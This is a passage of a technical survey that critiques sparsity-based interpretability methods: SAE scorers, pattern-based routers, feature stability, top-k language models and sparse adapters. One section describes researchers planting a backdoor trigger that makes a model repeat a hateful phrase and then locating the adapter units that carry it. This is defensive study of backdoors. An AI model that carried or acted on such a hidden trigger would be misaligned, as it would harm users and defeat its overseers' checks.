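| Input to the scorer | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
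| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Sparse activations of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

The selected directions matched the accuracy of the full hidden state, but random directions came within three points. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from having any few hundred numbers from a redundant hidden state, as in the earlier tests with random dimensions.

For TruthfulQA, four of the ten top-ranked features had labels about judging statements: "Concluding or summarizing statements", "Negation or disagreement", "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". These labels describe when the sparse activation is above zero, but the dot product is almost never zero, and other features affect it. In the example with three features in two dimensions, a first feature at strength 2 gives a dot product of −1 with the second feature's direction, even though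 the second feature is inactive. A scorer using this number would respond to the first feature, but the response would be attributed to the second feature's label. The sparse activations avoid most of this problem, but using them lowered accuracy by about two points.

Liu and colleagues also used the scorers to filter data for training a chatbot. The model wrote pairs of answers, and they discarded pairs in which the supposedly better answer got the lower score. The chatbot trained with the sparse scorer reached 79.9% on SafeRLHF, compared with 78.7% with the dense one, and 60.4% on red-teaming, compared with 59.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute these gains to the selected directions changing less between human-labelled data and the model's own answers. The two test sets had only about 1,000 pairs each, so differences this small could be chance.

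### From features to readable rules

SAE features can also guide the design of simpler features that need no neural network. In *Routing Without Embeddings*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied routers, which pick the language model that should answer a query. They ran Gemma 2 2B and its SAE on about 20,000 documents and grouped the 16,384 SAE features into 128 families of features that tended to be active on the same documents. They gave Claude Opus 5 descriptions of each family, and it wrote regular expressions (text-search patterns) to imitate the family. One pattern counts digits, so it gives 3 for "Add 17 and 8."

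For each family, they kept the pattern whose counts best matched how often the family's features were active. A forest of decision trees then used the 128 counts to predict how well each candidate model would answer. The finished router picked the model with the highest prediction, without running the SAE.

The table gives the average score of the selected models' answers on four benchmarks. Always using the best single model scored 73.5%.

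| Input to the router | Forest | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| 128 text patterns | 76.4% | 75.2% |
| Word and character frequencies | 75.7% | 74.4% |
| Hidden state of Qwen2.5 0.5B | 76.3% | 74.5% |
| Hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B | 76.4% | 74.4% |

The single-tree column is more relevant to explanation because a person can follow one tree from start to finish, but not hundreds at once. The patterns also had their clearest advantage with a single tree.

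The SAE helped modestly. Patterns that Claude wrote without any information from it still scored 75.7% with the forest. The final patterns also matched their families only roughly, with a rank correlation of 0.47 on new documents, so a pattern is not an explanation of the SAE features that inspired it.

The result also does not show that routing depends only on punctuation and layout. The instructions to Claude forbade words that carry a topic, so the patterns could detect a subject only indirectly, for example through chemical formulas or the section signs in legal texts. There are also fewer than 128 distinct patterns, since five of them count capitalised words in the same way and three count digits. Still, this is the only design in this group whose inputs need no interpretation, because the router receives only the patterns' counts and anyone can check what each pattern counts.

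### Would another autoencoder find the same features?

When a gate selects SAE features, the features it picks depend on the dictionary as well as the gate. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs on the same GPT-2 hidden states in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This rule is fairly generous, since it accepts directions up to about 45 degrees apart.

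With 16,384 features and k = 64, 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

Removing the unstable features hurt the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their being active less often. The unstable features also had more superficial labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

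Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the space they spanned did. A small simulation with 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single two-dimensional plane shows how this can happen. SAEs found the 80 features almost every time. Each direction they learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. In distributed alignment search, too, many sets of learned directions can describe the same space equally well.

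If a gate keeps unstable features, retraining the SAE may produce different labels for the same information. A safer approach would be to train several SAEs, restrict the gate to features that keep reappearing, and describe the rest as a group. The accuracy figures for SARM and SparseRM don't measure feature stability, because a different dictionary could give an equally accurate scorer.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few of the features were stable, but automatic labels could still score highly. So a sparse feature can have a label that predicts when it is active even if the network has learned nothing. One likely reason is that a random network's hidden state still depends on the input token, and a label such as "active on this token" is easy to get right.

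### Training under a top-k limit

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network whose features may not match what the model uses. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by making the model's own hidden states sparse. Every layer except the last two keeps the 64 largest values among its 1,024 or 2,048 hidden dimensions and sets the others to zero.

This method has no gate logits, so it keeps the largest activations, like the rule in the first section. That rule failed because a large activation may not affect the model's choice. But in this case the whole network is trained under the rule, so it can learn to encode the information it uses in large activations.

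The limit comes in gradually. A layer's output is

y = α f(x) + (1 − α) f(x) * m,

where f is a function such as ReLU, m is the top-k mask, and α falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of training. Kept dimensions always have their full value, and dropped ones shrink. For example, with k = 2 and α = 0.25, document A's hidden state (3, 4, 8, 1, 2) becomes (0.75, 4, 8, 0.25, 0.5). For the last 80% of training the masks are hard.

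The table compares 24-layer models trained on the same 20 billion tokens. Guessing would score about 25% on the two multiple-choice tests.

| Measure | 1,024 dims, dense | 1,024, top-k | 2,048 dims, dense | 2,048, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 11.8 | 15.0 | 9.3 | 11.6 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 56.3% | 30.5% | 64.1% | 32.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 32.1% | 26.0% | 37.5% | 27.9% |
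| LAMBADA (guessing the last word) | 31.6% | 33.3% | 38.8% | 35.1% |

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the limit does not materially degrade performance. The ARC-Easy results contradict this, since the top-k models lost most of the dense models' advantage over guessing. On some other tests, the dense models also scored close to chance, so there was little performance to lose.

A small k may not be the main reason perplexity rises. In an eight-layer model with 1,024 dimensions, perplexity was 14.7 without the limit, 15.8 with 512 dimensions kept and 16.1 with 64. Most of the increase was already present at 512, so it could come from f, which sets negative values to zero if it is ReLU.

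The dense layers at the end make the model's choices harder to explain, because the model picks its next token from them. In the eight-layer model, making the last two layers sparse too raised perplexity from 16.1 to 19.4.

### How specific is a sparse dimension?

To measure interpretability, Takahashi and colleagues calculated how widely each dimension's activity spreads over the vocabulary. If p_t is token t's share of a dimension's average activations, the token entropy is

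H = −Σ p_t log p_t.

The entropy was mostly between 8 and 9.5 in the dense model and between 6 and 7 in the sparse layers. An even spread over about 8,100 tokens has an entropy of 9, and an even spread over about 665 has an entropy of 6.5.

But a top-k cut can lower this number without changing what a dimension responds to. Suppose a dimension has the value 3 on ten work-related tokens and 1 on 990 others. Its entropy is 6.9. If the cut removes all the 1s, the entropy drops to 2.3, though the dimension still responds most strongly to the same ten tokens. Applying the same cut to the dense model's hidden states before measuring would make the comparison fairer. The formula also assumes that activations are never negative, which isn't true of ordinary hidden dimensions.

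A second measure, semantic entropy, was also lower in the sparse layers. It measures how varied the pairwise similarities are among the tokens that strongly activate a dimension. A low score doesn't necessarily mean the tokens are similar, because tokens that were all equally unrelated would also score low.

The steering examples are more direct evidence. Adding a constant to dimension 894 at layer 22, which Takahashi and colleagues had labelled "work", turned a story opening into a passage about a power plant and its engine. Steering a dimension labelled "number" produced a stream of number words with no grammar. These dimensions clearly affect the output, but the examples were hand-picked, and there was no comparison with steering a dense model.

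A useful property of this design is that a dimension can keep its meaning from layer to layer. Early in training, dimension 894 responded to the word "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers. With SAEs, researchers would have to match features between separate dictionaries to track a word this way. However, a different dimension could respond to "work" after a new training run.

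### More interpretability, less sparsity?

In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) used top-k gates only during training. They trained a model with about three million parameters on simple children's stories. Each gate kept k neurons or attention units in a layer, using a straight-through estimator. The network ran in two parallel streams, one with the gates and one without, and training minimised the sum of their prediction losses. Afterwards they removed the gates, leaving an ordinary dense model.

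The table shows results for the version in which each layer's gate used only that layer's input. The circuit is the set of connections that matter when the model identifies who receives something in a sentence. The next row gives the average number of active features in an SAE trained on the model.

| Measure | No gates | k = 8 | k = 4 | k = 2 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections in the circuit | 79 | 36 | 30 | 54 | 36 |
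| Active SAE features | 7.2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Perplexity | 5.7 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| L1 norm | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Another version computed all its gates from a first pass through the network. Automatic labels also predicted its neurons' activity slightly better, with the average correlation rising from 0.41 to 0.46.

The paper's subtitle, "More Interpretability, Less Sparsity", refers to the last row. Interpretability could increase while sparsity decreased because the limit applied only to the gated stream. Training required the model to predict decently from k units per layer, which rewards putting important information in a few units. It did not discourage the other units from being active in the ungated stream, which is the model that remains after training.

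However, the L1 norm is a poor measure of sparsity. It adds up absolute values, so (4, 0, 0, 0) has a norm of 4 and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a norm of only 2, although the first vector is much sparser. The gated models may simply have larger values. Ferrao and colleagues also say in one place that the norm is of activations and in another that it is of weights, which makes the finding even harder to interpret. A count of units above some threshold would have shown which models were sparser.

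The circuit also doesn't shrink steadily as k falls. It was smallest at k = 4 and nearly twice as large at k = 2. Its size depends on a fixed cut-off for which connections matter, so a model that is worse at the task could appear to have a simpler circuit.

### Adapters whose units can't rotate

The adapters of Masiak and colleagues apply a top-k limit only to what a model learns in fine-tuning. An ordinary low-rank adapter adds BAx to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input, A computes a few internal values, and each column of B is the vector that one of those values adds. For any invertible matrix M,

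BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA),

so infinitely many sets of internal values give the same adapter. Suppose an adapter has two values, 3 and 1, with output vectors b₁ and b₂, so it adds 3b₁ + b₂. You could replace the values with their sum and difference, 4 and 2, and the vectors with (b₁ + b₂)/2 and (b₁ − b₂)/2. The total is still 3b₁ + b₂. There is no reason to label either pair of values rather than the other.

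The sparse version adds B TopK(ReLU(Ax)) instead. With k = 1, the original pair gives 3b₁ and the new pair gives 2b₁ + 2b₂, so they are no longer equivalent. The only changes that always preserve the output are reordering the units and scaling them all by the same positive number. Each unit therefore has a definite role within a trained adapter, though a second training run could still learn different units.

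Masiak and colleagues then looked for the units behind the trigger they had planted, which makes the model repeat a hateful phrase. They ranked the units by their effect on pairs of prompts with and without the trigger, and tested larger and larger groups from the top of the list. A group had to pass two tests on new prompts:

- **Necessity:** with the group switched off, the phrase never appears.
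- **Sufficiency:** with every other adapter unit switched off, the phrase appears as reliably as before, allowing for sampling error.

The tests switch off a unit without replacing it in the top k, so they measure only the effect of removing it.

In all three language models tested, the sparse adapters needed far smaller groups of units than dense adapters of the same rank, up to ten times smaller. Switching off the group removed the phrase on at least 99.9% of further trigger prompts. If the adapter covered several layers, the model then followed normal instructions about as well as one that had never learned the trigger. In dense adapters, the group included at least half of all units and was no more specific to the trigger than a random set of the same size.

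They also checked the search on adapters in which they had restricted the trigger's training examples to a known set of units. The groups they found were mostly within that set, far more than expected by chance.

This is the strongest causal evidence for units built to be sparse. But the comparison is unfair to the dense adapter, because its units are an arbitrary choice among many equivalent ones. A rotation might concentrate the trigger in a few directions, but the search didn't try any rotations. A trigger with a fixed response is also about the simplest behaviour a model can learn. A preference between two good answers may not fit into a small group of units, whether or not they are built to be sparse.

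### What would a fair test hold fixed?

These comparisons involve differences other than sparsity. The top-k language models and the adapters also gained a nonlinear function on each unit, which by itself gives the axes a special role. SAEs have many more units than the hidden states they describe. The top-k and self-ablating models predicted text less well than their dense counterparts, and a weaker model may look simpler because it has learned less.

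The SAE study by Gerasimov and colleagues is the closest thing to a controlled test. Lowering k from 80 to 32 with everything else fixed raised the share of stable features from 50% to 62%, but lowered the variance the SAE explained from 90% to 86%. The method mattered more than the number of active features. An SAE with an L1 penalty and about 62 active features had only 0.3% unstable features, compared with 10% for the top-k SAE with 64, though it explained less variance (83% compared with 89%). Reproducible features also aren't necessarily meaningful.

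To test whether sparsity makes units easier to interpret, researchers would need to train a network several times with the same data, width and nonlinear function, changing only k. One version should keep every unit, so that it has the nonlinear function but no limit on active units. They should compare models with equal perplexity, for example by stopping the better model's training early, and include a control with random masks of the same size.

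The measure of interpretability must not depend on how often a unit is active. Token entropy does depend on this, and label scores on activating text probably do too, given the results on the untrained GPT-2. A better test would label each unit and use the label to predict how the model's choice will change when someone alters that unit on a new input. The changes to the units should be equally large in every model, because a sparse unit that jumps from 0 to 30 will have a visible effect whatever it represents.
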